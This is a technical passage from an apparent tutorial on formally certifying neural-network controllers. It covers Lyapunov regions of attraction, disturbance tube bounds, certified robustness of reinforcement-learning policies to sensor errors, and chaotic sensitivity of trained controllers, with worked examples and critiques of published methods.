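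The last step can discard most of what the solver verified. For the linear loop with V = x₁² + 5x₂² and the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1, the smallest value of V on the boundary is 1, at (±1, 0). The certified region is therefore the ellipse V < 1, which fills only 35% of the square, even though the loop converges from every point in the plane.

Rounder sublevel sets fit a box better. Ledesma Martin and Pauli held μ at 0.5 on a simulated pendulum and found that reducing ν from 16 to 1 increased the certified area from 232 to 1,511. It also improved the guaranteed δ from ε/32 to ε/2. They warn that bounds this tight can make the network too rigid to train.

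### Trajectories that leave the verified region

A common mistake is to stop at the fourth step and treat all of X as a region of attraction. V decreases everywhere in the square above, but a trajectory that starts at the corner (1, 1) leaves the square at once, because its first coordinate grows at speed 3. Leaving the square does no harm in that loop because V also decreases outside it, but a proof that covers only the square does not show this.

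In the loop x⁺ = 2x, where x⁺ is the next state, every state except the target, 0, doubles at each step. Let V(x) be 100|x| for |x| up to 0.01 and 0.01/|x| beyond that. V is continuous, zero at 0 and positive elsewhere, and each step from a state with |x| ≥ 0.01 halves it. A solver that checks whether V decreases for |x| ≤ 1 but skips the states within 0.01 of the target would find no violation, although every trajectory that starts in the checked region eventually leaves it and never returns.

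The problem appears in the fifth step. States in the interval can reach |x| = 2 in one time step, and the smallest value of V between 1 and 2 is 0.005. Inside the interval, V is below 0.005 only for |x| < 0.00005, so the certified set lies entirely within the part that the solver skipped.

Published results need the same scrutiny. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, prove decrease over a whole box and say that this usually certifies a larger volume than methods that look for a region of attraction. One of their test systems is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, on the box where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10. Starting from (10, 10), x₁ rises to about 8,100 before falling back toward 0. This system does converge from every starting point, but decrease inside the box does not prove that, because trajectories can leave the box.

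The problem is unavoidable for a mechanical system whose state includes a position and its velocity, because a box around rest always contains states at the edge of the position range that are still moving outwards. The two-link robot arm that Yarbrough and colleagues certify with a neural controller is one such system. The largest sublevel set inside the box would be a valid region, though smaller than the box.

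Their epidemic models are a favourable case because the equations themselves keep every trajectory in the box. Each state variable is the infection level at one node of a network, between 0 and 1, and infection cannot fall at level 0 or rise at level 1.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) lets the certified set touch the boundary of the box, provided the velocity points inwards wherever it does. The certified set can therefore be larger than one that must stay clear of the boundary.

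### The gap around the target

Solvers skip a small neighbourhood of the target because the decrease in V approaches zero there. In the running example, V = x² changes at a rate of only −2 × 10⁻¹² at x = 10⁻⁶, which is smaller than the error in most computed bounds. Yarbrough and colleagues skip a radius of 10⁻⁶. They report radii of about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL, 10⁻² for LyZNet and 0.1 for the method of Li and colleagues.

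The state may never settle inside such a gap. With the rounded neuron of the previous section, V = x² still decreases for every |x| from 0.01 to 1.9. A proof that skips |x| < 0.01 is therefore correct, although the state never settles at 0. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that a proof with a gap can establish practical stability but does not establish asymptotic stability.

One solution is to claim only what the proof covers. Li and colleagues exclude a sublevel set V ≤ c₁ from the proof instead of a ball or a box. If V decreases everywhere between c₁ and a larger value c₂, and the boundary condition holds, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and never leaves it, which is enough for many tasks.

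To prove convergence to the target itself, we need a separate local argument. In the running example, the velocity is −x plus a remainder of size at most (2/3)|x|³, so V = x² changes at a rate of at most −2x² + (4/3)x⁴. This bound is negative for 0 < |x| < 1.22, which covers any gap a solver is likely to leave.

The same idea works in several dimensions. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use an SMT solver outside a small ball. Inside the ball, they linearise the loop and find a quadratic Lyapunov function by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. The two proofs have to overlap. The set that every trajectory enters, according to the outer proof, should lie inside a sublevel set of the local function. Otherwise a trajectory could enter the ball and leave it again.

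Linearisation also requires a derivative at the target. A controller made of rectified linear units may have a kink there, and the local argument must then cover each linear piece around the target.

### How the methods differ

Li and colleagues aim for the largest possible region. They build on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function W that is 0 at the target and rises to 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. One such function is

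W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|^p dt),

where the integral runs over the whole future of the trajectory from x. If the trajectory never converges, W is 1. In the running example, with a = 1 and p = 2, W is about 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.61 at 1, 0.99 at 1.5 and 1 from 1.915 onwards.

A network trained to resemble W provides a running estimate of where the region ends. The training uses this estimate to draw some states from inside the region and some from outside. Random sampling would rarely land inside, since the region for the cart-pole fills less than 1% of the training box. The training box also grows to include the furthest states that converging trajectories visit. A second stage then removes counterexamples.

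*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) designs V for fast verification. Its networks have a preset Lipschitz constant, which is used to derive limits on the second and third derivatives. With those limits, the value and slope of V at the centre of a box bound V over the whole box, with an error proportional to the square of the box's width, whereas a Lipschitz constant alone gives an error proportional to the width. In n dimensions, the worst-case number of boxes for a tolerance τ therefore grows like (1/τ)^(n/2) instead of (1/τ)^n. For four dimensions and τ = 0.001, this means a million boxes instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

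Their solver may accept a violation smaller than τ, so the proof is strict only if the decrease they require of V exceeds τ everywhere outside the gap. They also require V to decrease under a bounded disturbance, so they prove that the state ends up near the target.

Yarbrough and colleagues use a V made of rectified linear units, which divides the state space into polyhedra and is linear on each. Their program lists all the polyhedra. V takes its smallest value on each polyhedron at a corner, so checking the corners proves positivity. The gradient of V is constant on each polyhedron, so the decrease check has to bound only the vector field. On the two-link arm, their program took 143 seconds for a single check of a valid V, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck timed out after an hour.

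Listing the polyhedra also helps with retraining because it produces more counterexamples. On an early candidate V for the Lorenz system, a three-dimensional model from meteorology, all three tools found a counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve went on to find 221 in 12 seconds, one in every polyhedron where the check failed.

Hu and colleagues start without the plant's equations. They assume that the dynamics are a weighted sum of functions from a known library, and recover the unknown weights from measured states, inputs and velocities. For the running example's plant, with a library of x, u and sin(x), this takes at least three samples, and three suitable ones would give weights of 1, 1 and 0. Noisy data leave the weights uncertain, so another version of the method seeks a single V that works for every model that fits the measurements. If the plant contains a term missing from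 the library, the proof does not apply to that plant.

The table gives results for systems with a neural controller.

| Method | System | State variables | Certified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | pendulum, strong motor | 2 | area 2,947 | 4 s |
| Li and colleagues | cart-pole | 4 | volume 306 | 21 h |
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | pendulum | 2 | area 821 | 4 min, with training |
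| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | path tracking | 2 | area 24 | 3 min, with training |
| Wei and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | 72–75% of the state space | 1 s |
| Wei and colleagues | unicycle path following | 2 | 62–64% of the state space | 2 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | two-link arm | 4 | decrease on a box with sides of π/4; invariance not shown | 53 min, with training |

The areas cannot be used to rank the methods, because the plants differ. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's motor can deliver 6 newton-metres of torque and gravity exerts at most 0.74 on their pendulum, so the motor can hold it at any angle. Their training region extends to 12 radians, almost two full turns each way. When Li and colleagues gave their pendulum a weaker motor, the certified area fell from 2,947 to 1,169.

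Comparisons on the same plant are more informative. On Li and colleagues' cart-pole, their method certified a volume of 306 and succeeded in all five runs, while the best earlier method certified a volume of 0.93 and succeeded in one run out of five. On Wei and colleagues' pendulum, the certified region covered 23% of the state space with the linear quadratic regulator and 29% with an earlier neural method.

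A more flexible Lyapunov function does not always give a larger certified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also paired a neural controller with a plain quadratic V, and on the path-tracking task its average certified area was 56, more than twice that of their best neural V.

The timings also depend on who runs the comparison. Li and colleagues report that their extended version of α,β-CROWN is 40 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal on two-dimensional systems. When Yarbrough and colleagues applied Li and colleagues' method to the two-link arm, two runs certified only a vanishingly small region and the others produced no certificate. Its developers might have tuned it better.

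### Certified regions against simulated ones

A certified region can be much smaller than the true one even when the controller is good. After training, Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarged the verified box in rings without changing the controller or V. On the pendulum, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821, so the first certificate covered at most about 16% of the states from which the controller works. The enlarged region may also be too small, since the expansion stops at the first ring that fails to verify.

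In higher dimensions, simulated regions often have no complete proof. For three systems with six state variables, Li and colleagues report large regions in which a strong gradient search found no violation of the Lyapunov conditions, but their solver could not prove those conditions. For one system, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the solver proved after 58 hours that no trajectory leaves the set V ≤ 0.2. It checked only a thin band around the edge of that set, so the proof does not show that trajectories inside converge.

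For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the only evidence is from simulations. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged. If the draws were independent, the formula from the previous section gives a failure probability below about 1.4 in 100,000, with 99.9999% confidence. But longer gradient searches often found states where V increases.

The cart-pole experiments also show that a controller can converge in simulation without a valid V. After the first training stage alone, every run passed the trajectory test, but none passed the gradient search. The controller was apparently already good, but V did not yet prove it. Only the second stage, which trained on the counterexamples, produced a V that the solver could verify.

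Of the systems with neural controllers that these methods have fully verified, the largest is Wei and colleagues' industrial robot arm, which has eight state variables. The decrease check took 9.5 hours on a consumer graphics card, even though V had only two layers. Halving the Lipschitz constant of V cut this to 5.1 hours. Their planar quadrotor, with six state variables, took about 8 minutes.

Yarbrough and colleagues reached ten state variables, but on an epidemic model without a controller. Training and proof together took 77 seconds. The V for this model had only 107 polyhedra, compared with 3,010 for the four-dimensional arm and 10,868 for the three-dimensional Lorenz system. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty on its own. The arm's dynamics are much harder to bound, and they include a controller with four layers of 64 neurons.

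## When the perturbation continues: sensor error and lasting disturbance

The δ in the previous sections bounds a single displacement at the start of a run. A miscalibrated sensor or a steady crosswind displaces the state again at every step, and these displacements can add up to more than ε even if each is far smaller than δ.

In the running example with a computer that reads the state every 0.1 units of time, each step multiplies the gap between two trajectories by at most 0.940 for |x| up to 0.5. A single displacement therefore never grows, and δ = ε = 0.05 is correct. But if a push adds 0.01 to the state at every step, starting from rest at 0, the state is 0.051 away from 0 after seven steps, even though each addition is only a fifth of δ. The state settles 0.096 away from 0, almost twice the tolerance ε.

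The total displacement is bounded because old displacements shrink as new ones are added. If each step multiplies the existing displacement by at most ρ and then adds at most w, the total is at most w + ρw + ρ²w + …, which equals w/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1. Here the bound is about 0.17.

### The tube bound

The same argument works in continuous time. Suppose the loop contracts at rate λ in a region and the push never exceeds W. Let d(t) be the distance between the disturbed trajectory and the nominal one, which the loop would follow without the push. Contraction shrinks this distance at a rate of at least λd, and the push lengthens it at a rate of at most W, so

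d′ ≤ −λd + W.

Multiplying by exp(λt) and integrating gives

d(t) ≤ exp(−λt) d(0) + (W/λ)(1 − exp(−λt)).

The first term is the initial displacement, which decays, and the second rises towards W/λ. The disturbed state therefore ends up in a tube of radius W/λ around the nominal path, and if it starts on the path, it never leaves the tube.

In the running example, λ is 0.573 for |x| up to 0.5, so a push of at most 0.1 gives a radius of 0.175. A constant push of 0.1 moves the resting point from 0 to only 0.101. The bound is loose because 0.573 is the contraction rate at the edge of the interval, while the rate at 0 is 1. If the state starts at 0, we can tighten the bound by using the rate over a smaller interval. The state never gets beyond 0.175, and within that distance the rate is at least 0.940, which reduces the radius to 0.106. Repeating this step reduces it to 0.102.

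A sensor error reaches the plant through the controller. The neuron's output changes by at most 2 per unit of input, so a sensor error of 0.1 acts as a disturbance of at most 0.2. The resulting tube has a radius of 0.349, while the true offset under a constant error is 0.201.

A steeper controller helps against pushes much more than against sensor errors. With a linear controller u = −kx on this plant, a constant push W moves the resting point by W/(k − 1), and a constant sensor error e moves it by ke/(k − 1). For disturbances of 0.1, raising k from 1.1 to 11 reduces the offset from 1 to 0.01 for the push, but only from 1.1 to 0.11 for the sensor error. No value of k brings the offset from a sensor error below the error itself.

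With a weighted norm, the radius is also multiplied by the factor for converting between weighted and ordinary lengths. The linear loop of the earlier section contracts at rate 0.5 with a conversion factor of 4, so its tube has a radius of 8W, although the worst constant push moves its resting point by 4.24W. For the quadrotor that Harapanahalli and colleagues certified, the rate is 0.1 and the factor is 7.07, so the radius is about 71W. A tolerance of 0.05 then allows a lasting push of only 0.0007, a tenth of the δ for a single displacement.

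If trajectories separate at a rate of up to c instead of contracting, there is no limiting radius, but the same derivation gives a bound of W(exp(cT) − 1)/c at the horizon T.

### A push stronger than the controller

Using the formula W/λ without checking the region can give a badly wrong answer. For the steady drift of 0.6 in the earlier example, the formula gives a radius of 1.05, although no trajectory that starts near 0 stays there.

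The neuron's net pull towards 0 is at most 0.533, so any larger constant push drives the state away from 0 without bound, regardless of the δ certified for a single displacement. The same threshold applies to a constant sensor error.

The tube bound for |x| up to 0.5 needs a proof that the disturbed state stays in that interval. The inward speed at both ends is 0.424, so no push weaker than that can carry the state out. The pushes of 0.1 and 0.2 above are both below this limit.

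A push below 0.533 can still shrink the region of attraction. A constant push of 0.5 moves the upper unstable equilibrium from 1.915 to 1.10. A trajectory starting at 1.5 then diverges, although it would return to 0 in the undisturbed loop. A trajectory starting at 0 settles at 0.67.

### Protecting one action from a wrong reading

Most reinforcement learning certificates deal with sensor error, often for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. These controllers commonly learn a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward after taking it, and pick the action with the highest Q-value.

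CARRL, the robust reinforcement learning method in Everett's tutorial, keeps the trained network but changes how the controller chooses actions. It uses the kind of network bounds described earlier to compute a lower bound on each action's Q-value over every state that could have produced the current sensor reading, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose swerving has a Q-value of 10 at the reading but only 2 at another possible state, while braking has a Q-value of 8 at the reading and at least 7 at every possible state. An ordinary controller would swerve because it compares only the Q-values at the reading, but CARRL would brake.

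CARRL protects one action at a time. The network's value for braking at the true state is at least 7, but that value is a learned estimate, and the real return may be lower. CARRL also does not bound how far the trajectory moves.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, change the network instead, so that small errors can't alter its choice. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the reading many times, average the Q-values and pick the action with the highest average. Averaging limits how fast the Q-values can change with the reading. The choice stays the same for any error up to the radius

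r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible output is 0 and its highest is 1, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

For example, suppose the outputs range from 0 to 10, the two highest averages are 8 and 6, and σ is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, so r is 0.05 × 0.588, or 0.029. An error of size r changes each Φ⁻¹ value by at most r/σ. The formula for r includes a factor of one half because an error can lower the best action's value and raise the runner-up's at the same time. At r = 0.029, both averages could reach 7.08.

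In practice, a program estimates the averages from samples, so it must allow for sampling error. With 10,000 samples and a 1% chance of error on each average, the allowance is 0.15, which reduces r to 0.025. The program also estimates the network's output range from a finite set of states. It clips any output outside that range, so a poor estimate can worsen the choice of action but does not invalidate the radius.

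A larger σ does not always give a larger radius. More noise makes the averages change more slowly, but it also brings the two highest averages closer together. The radius also varies from state to state, and in the game Pong it rises and falls periodically.

CROP's radius protects one action, but it can sometimes protect a whole trajectory. If only the readings are wrong, the environment is deterministic, and the error stays within the radius at every state on the undisturbed path, the controller takes the same actions and follows the same path. If the radius is too small at even one state, the controller may take a different action there and reach states that nobody has checked. For such cases, Wu, Li and colleagues derive separate lower bounds on the return over a finite horizon. A crosswind would also invalidate the trajectory guarantee, because it moves the state itself.

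### Protecting the return

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) certifies a controller's expected return, the average total reward over many runs. The controller runs with Gaussian noise added to every reading. Test runs under this noise give a lower bound on the expected return that still holds when an adversary adds further errors to the readings.

Suppose 1,000 test runs with σ = 0.1 all return at least 100, and no run can return less than zero. With 99% confidence, the probability of a return of at least 100 is then 0.949 or more. To certify an expected return of 50, the paper's formula allows errors up to

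τ = σ (Φ⁻¹(0.949) − Φ⁻¹(50/100)) = 0.163.

However, τ limits the error over the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors at every step. A constant sensor error can therefore be no larger than 0.163/√200, or 0.0115, over 200 steps, and no larger than 0.00115 over 20,000 steps. A tube bound does not shrink in this way as the run gets longer.

CAMP is a training method that enlarges τ. The certified radius comes from sampling and a numerical search, so training can't maximise it directly. CAMP instead maximises a differentiable stand-in built from the radii at single steps. Training on the stand-in can distort the Q-values, so a second network learns them in the ordinary way and the protected network imitates its actions. Wang, Moore and colleagues report up to twice the certified expected return of earlier methods. The certificate doesn't cover individual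 actions or the path. A controller that must run with added noise also usually gets a lower return than one that doesn't.

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, get a bound on the return without test runs. For a controller that draws its actions from a probability distribution, a small enough error of size ε in every reading lowers the expected return by at most

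R_max · L · ε / (1 − γ)².

R_max is the largest reward per step, and L limits how fast the action probabilities change with the reading. With discount factor γ, a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now.

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, L = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01/0.0001 = 100. The largest possible return, 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, is also 100, so the certificate doesn't rule out losing the entire return.

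The bound is so weak because its denominator contains the square of 1 − γ. A wrong reading moves at most Lε of the probability to different actions. The bound counts each such change as a loss of all future reward, which can be as much as R_max/(1 − γ), and summing these losses over all steps gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ). It has no term for recovery, unlike the tube bound, which includes the contraction rate λ. As a share of the largest possible return, the bound is Lε/(1 − γ), so it is informative only if Lε is well below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the same controller and sensor would be guaranteed to lose at most 10% of that return.

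Realistic values of L make a useful bound harder to obtain. For a controller with two actions, the paper's upper limit on L is twice the product of the layer norms. Three layers of norm 5 give a limit of 250. With L = 250 and γ = 0.99, the sensor error would have to be below 0.00004 for the bound to be informative.

Deterministic controllers need a different constant, which includes a limit on how fast the environment's next-state probabilities change. The paper measures this change by total variation, which is 1 for any two certain but different outcomes, however close they are. A deterministic environment therefore generally has no finite limit, so the bound does not apply. This affects the paper's own tests on simulated walking robots, because their physics simulator is deterministic.

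### A wrong model as a disturbance

The tube bound can also cover an error in the plant's equation. In the earlier case, where the true drift is 1.1x instead of x and the push is at most 0.05, the bound gives a radius of 0.087. The state actually returns to 0, because the push shrinks to 0 as x does. The bound doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the maximum size of the error.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, build the disturbance into a Lyapunov function V. V must also act as a barrier, so it must be low at every permitted start and high at every unsafe state. Ordinarily, V has to decrease from each state to the next until the loop reaches a goal region. They require V to be lower than its current value at every state within a given distance of the predicted next state. The loop then reaches the goal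 and avoids unsafe states even if a disturbance of up to that size occurs at every step.

They call this distance δ, but it limits a disturbance that recurs at every step, whereas elsewhere in this subject δ limits a single displacement. If V normally falls by at least m per step and has Lipschitz constant L, any distance below m/L is safe. For their pendulum, m was 0.005 in training, and the best method limited L to 3, or 4.24 after conversion to the maximum norm, which guarantees safety only for distances up to about 0.0012. Checking the condition directly with a verifier proved safety up to 0.0084, seven times as much.

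The table compares four training methods on that pendulum and on a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task with four state variables. The success rates come from 10,000 simulated starts, with a search for the most harmful disturbance at each step.

| Training | Pendulum: certified size | Pendulum: success at 0.01 | Docking: certified size | Docking: success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 34% |
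| Limited Lipschitz constant of V | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 83% |
| Larger required fall in V | 0.0033 | 69% | 0.0156 | 86% |
| Harmful disturbances in training | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 17% |

Training on harmful disturbances worked best on the pendulum but did worse than standard training in docking, where the test disturbances were five times larger than those used in training. Under random disturbances of up to 0.05, every method succeeded in every run on both tasks. Random disturbances partly cancel out, so success under them is weak evidence that a controller can handle a constant disturbance of the same size.

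The certificate covers only the outcome, so the disturbed path may differ greatly from the undisturbed one. It also doesn't cover what happens after the loop reaches the goal region. Wang, Wu and Singh leave errors in observations and in the controller's output to future work.

### Deviation from a reference model

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) presents a method that certifies closeness to a path. The method compares the real plant under its network with a linear model under a trusted controller, both starting from the same state. The gap between them grows because the plant departs from the linear model and the network departs from the trusted controller.

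Unlike the tube bound above, the method keeps track of how an error varies with the state. It describes each error by an integral quadratic constraint, an inequality that links the error's input and output over time. For the drift error in the running example, the constraint could say that the error always lies between 0 and 0.1x. An optimisation program then looks for the smallest γ it can prove in

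‖y − ŷ‖ < γ √(‖r‖² + ‖x̂‖²),

where y and ŷ are the two outputs, r is the command signal and x̂ is the reference model's state. Here γ is a gain, unrelated to the discount factor above. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the signal's square integrated over time.

Zenati and Aouf first apply this to a one-joint robot arm controlled by a network with 13 hidden neurons. The plant error is the difference between an angle and its sine, for angles up to 90 degrees. They report γ = 0.04009, so if the command and the reference angle each have a root-mean-square size of 1 radian, that of the deviation is below 0.057 radians.

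They also draw an envelope from γ around the reference path and say the arm stays inside it at every moment. This does not follow in general, because a deviation of 1 radian lasting 0.01 seconds has an integrated norm of only 0.1. Another theorem in the paper bounds the peak deviation, which is the bound an envelope requires.

The published network slopes are also hard to reconcile with γ = 0.04009. They imply that, near rest, the network pushes the arm further from rest with about 11.2 units of angular acceleration per radian of displacement, while gravity pulls it back with 10. The arm would then move away from rest, and no finite γ could hold. The simulations show the arm following its reference, so a misreported slope seems more likely than an unstable controller.

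The second test is an Apollo-style lander descending to Mars, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons. γ is between 0.0988 and 0.1992 for the three position coordinates and between 0.0119 and 0.0244 for the velocities. If the reference lander's root-mean-square distance from its target is 4 km, a position coordinate with a γ of 0.0988 can have a root-mean-square error of about 400 metres. The paper labels one simulated descent a failed landing even though it stays inside the predicted envelope.

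### Replacing a predictive controller with a network

Model predictive control plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step, which can take too long on small hardware. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a network to copy the planner's actions. They allow for the network's error before training it, by treating any difference between its actions and the planner's as an input disturbance.

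The method works as follows:

1. Choose the largest copying error to allow, e.
2. Compute how far errors of this size could move the state after n steps. If the plant multiplies gaps by at most L_x per step and an input change by at most L_u, the limit is L_u·e·(L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1).
3. Make the planner keep at least that distance from every constraint on the state, and a distance e from the limits on its input.
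4. Train the network on the planner's actions at states spaced closely enough to guarantee an error below e everywhere.

For the running example's plant with steps of 0.1, L_x is 1.105 and L_u is 0.105. A copying error of 0.01 requires a margin of 0.064 after 20 steps and 1.47 after 50. The margin grows because the formula assumes nothing corrects the errors during the plan. With the neuron's contraction factor of 0.940, the same error could never move the state by more than about 0.018. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen acknowledge that the growing margin can leave no feasible plan in extreme cases.

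The spacing in the fourth step depends on how steeply both controllers can vary. If the network's error at the training states is at most e₀, and the planner and the network have Lipschitz constants L_p and L_n, every state must lie within

(e − e₀)/(L_p + L_n)

of a training state. With e = 0.01, e₀ = 0.002 and a sum of 4 for the Lipschitz constants, this distance is 0.002. An interval of length 1 then needs 250 training states, and a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs almost 4 billion in the maximum norm. The paper's own example, a simulated chemical reactor, has four state variables.

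The planner's actions can change abruptly where a different constraint becomes active, so the nearby training state must also lie in the same smooth piece of the planner. The theorem excludes the boundaries between pieces, and assumes that they have zero volume and that continuous random noise acts on the plant. Under these conditions, the network keeps the planner's constraint and stability guarantees with probability one.

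There is rarely a formula for the planner's Lipschitz constant, and the paper suggests finite differences as one way to estimate it. The estimate is a maximum over samples, so it may be too low. If it is, the training states are too far apart, and the copying error may exceed e between them.

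## What to do when δ is too small

A certificate is correct but useless if its δ is smaller than the disturbances the system will meet. The δ may be too small because the bound is loose, the horizon is too long, the region is too wide, or the closed loop really is sensitive to small disturbances. A sharper bound helps only when the bound is loose, so it makes sense to find the cause before choosing a remedy.

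### Finding the cause

The running example, dx/dt = x − 2 tanh(x), has a δ of only 0.0012 for ε = 0.05 if trajectories can start anywhere in |x| ≤ 1.9.

Searching in simulation for the pair of starts that separates most can help show whether a bound is loose. If two trajectories separate by more than ε, no δ larger than their initial distance is valid. Here, trajectories from 1.9 and 1.8987 are 0.053 apart at their widest, so no valid δ exceeds 0.0013 and a sharper proof could barely increase δ. For the linear loop, by contrast, Grönwall's inequality gave a δ of 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹, while the worst displacement the search found would still allow 0.032. A difference that large usually means the bound is loose, although the search may have missed the worst pair.

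To test the horizon, recompute δ for a shorter one. Over one unit of time, neighbours in the running example separate by a factor of at most exp(0.83), or 2.29, so δ rises to 0.022. If separations grow at a steady exponential rate λ, a displacement δ reaches the tolerance at

T = ln(ε/δ) / λ.

Separations grow by a factor of 2.72 in one Lyapunov time, 1/λ, so the effect of a small enough displacement stays within tolerance for several Lyapunov times. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state lose their meaning, but this is only a rule of thumb.

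Shortening the horizon also weakens the claim. Ten one-unit certificates do not combine into a ten-unit certificate, because the deviation at the end of each unit is the starting displacement for the next. A short horizon is enough if the comparison restarts regularly, for example when a planner computes a new path from the measured state.

An engineer can check whether the choice of region makes δ small by finding where the largest stretch occurs and recomputing δ without those states. With starting states limited to |x| ≤ 1.5, δ is 0.029 for all time, and with |x| ≤ 0.881 it is the full 0.05, so the small δ comes from the edge of the region. An engineer who needs the outer starting states can certify each part of the region with its own δ.

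If δ is still too small on the shortest horizon and smallest region the task allows, and simulated pairs confirm the growth, the loop itself is too sensitive and only a different controller or plant will help. The two simulations proposed earlier would check for this growth in the case of the published pendulum δ of 3.0 × 10⁻⁸.

### How sensitive trained controllers are

Young and Pugeault measured the sensitivity of controllers from three reinforcement learning algorithms: soft actor-critic, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of the environment and trains the controller on the model's predictions. They trained three controllers per algorithm on each of seven simulated tasks. They then displaced each of 20 starting states by 10⁻⁴ along each coordinate and tracked how the displacements grew over 1,000 steps. Displacements stop growing once the trajectories are as far apart as the motion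 allows, so they rescaled them every ten steps and averaged the logarithms of the growth.

The exponents were positive under every algorithm on all three tasks with a two-legged walker and on one with a running cheetah. On a point-mass task and two cart-pole tasks, soft actor-critic and TD3 gave negative exponents, but Dreamer V3 gave positive ones. A passive controller that takes no action gave an exponent of zero on every task, which suggests that the trained controllers create the sensitivity. But a zero exponent is not a goal in itself, because the passive controller earned much less reward, and a walker that takes no action presumably falls over.

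The walker and cheetah trajectories separate exponentially at first but stay within a bounded set of states. Young and Pugeault call this behaviour chaotic. A certificate with a small ε cannot hold for these trajectories for all time, however small δ is.

For Dreamer V3 on the Walker Stand task, the average exponent was 0.1688 per step. If every separation grew at exactly that rate, a tolerance of 0.05 over 100 steps would require a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This figure is only an illustration, because an average exponent does not limit the growth from the worst start or over the worst 100 steps. At the same rate, a displacement of 0.001 would reach the tolerance after 23 steps. A displacement a thousand times smaller would take only 41 steps longer, so reducing the disturbances does little to extend the horizon.

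*GIFT* (2026) estimated the same exponent from 100 starting states, and its results agree with the earlier measurement. In its tests, a soft actor-critic controller for a walking humanoid produced very different motions after a single displacement of 10⁻⁴. The paper's method, which fine-tunes trained controllers to make them more stable, reduced the exponents by about a factor of ten for both soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm. Reducing the exponent tenfold from 0.1688 would raise the illustrative δ to about 0.009.

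The reward is not always sensitive to small perturbations when the state is. Young and Pugeault also computed exponents for the sequence of rewards, and these were negative on the point-mass and cart-pole tasks, even where Dreamer V3 had made the state chaotic. If only some quantities matter, such as the pole's angle, a certificate for those alone may allow a larger δ. On the walker and cheetah tasks, however, the reward exponents were positive too.

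### Penalising divergence during training

A different controller can raise δ considerably, as the running example shows. Replace the neuron with

u = −2x for |x| ≤ 0.1,

u = −x − 0.1 for x > 0.1, and u = −x + 0.1 for x < −0.1.

The state now moves towards 0 at a constant speed of 0.1 until it is within 0.1 of 0, and then decays exponentially. The push never exceeds 2, the same limit as before, for |x| up to 1.9. No two trajectories move apart, so δ rises from 0.0012 to 0.05.

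The new controller is slower and weaker. From 1.9, the state takes 18 units of time to come within 0.1 of the target, compared with about 8 under the neuron. A steady push above 0.1 now drives the state away from 0, while the neuron could resist a push of up to 0.53. A training penalty on divergence may make a controller slower and weaker in the same way without anyone noticing, so it is worth testing the new controller against continuing disturbances as well.

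Young and Pugeault added such a penalty to Dreamer V3. The algorithm's model of the environment is random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. They predict three futures from each state and calculate the variance among the predicted states and among the model's internal states at each step. Adding the sum of these variances to the training loss favours controllers whose predicted futures stay close together. The variance is a substitute for the exponent, and they acknowledge that it works less well where the model predicts badly. The penalty may also favour situations that the model has learned well over those in which the loop is stable.

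The table shows average exponents and rewards for Dreamer V3 with and without the penalty. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Task | Exponent without | Exponent with | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
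| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

On Walker Stand, the lower exponent raises the illustrative δ over 100 steps from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to about 7 × 10⁻⁵. The other results are mixed. The exponent rose on Cartpole Swingup, the reward fell by 8% on Cheetah Run, and only the point mass reached a negative exponent. Each average comes from three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

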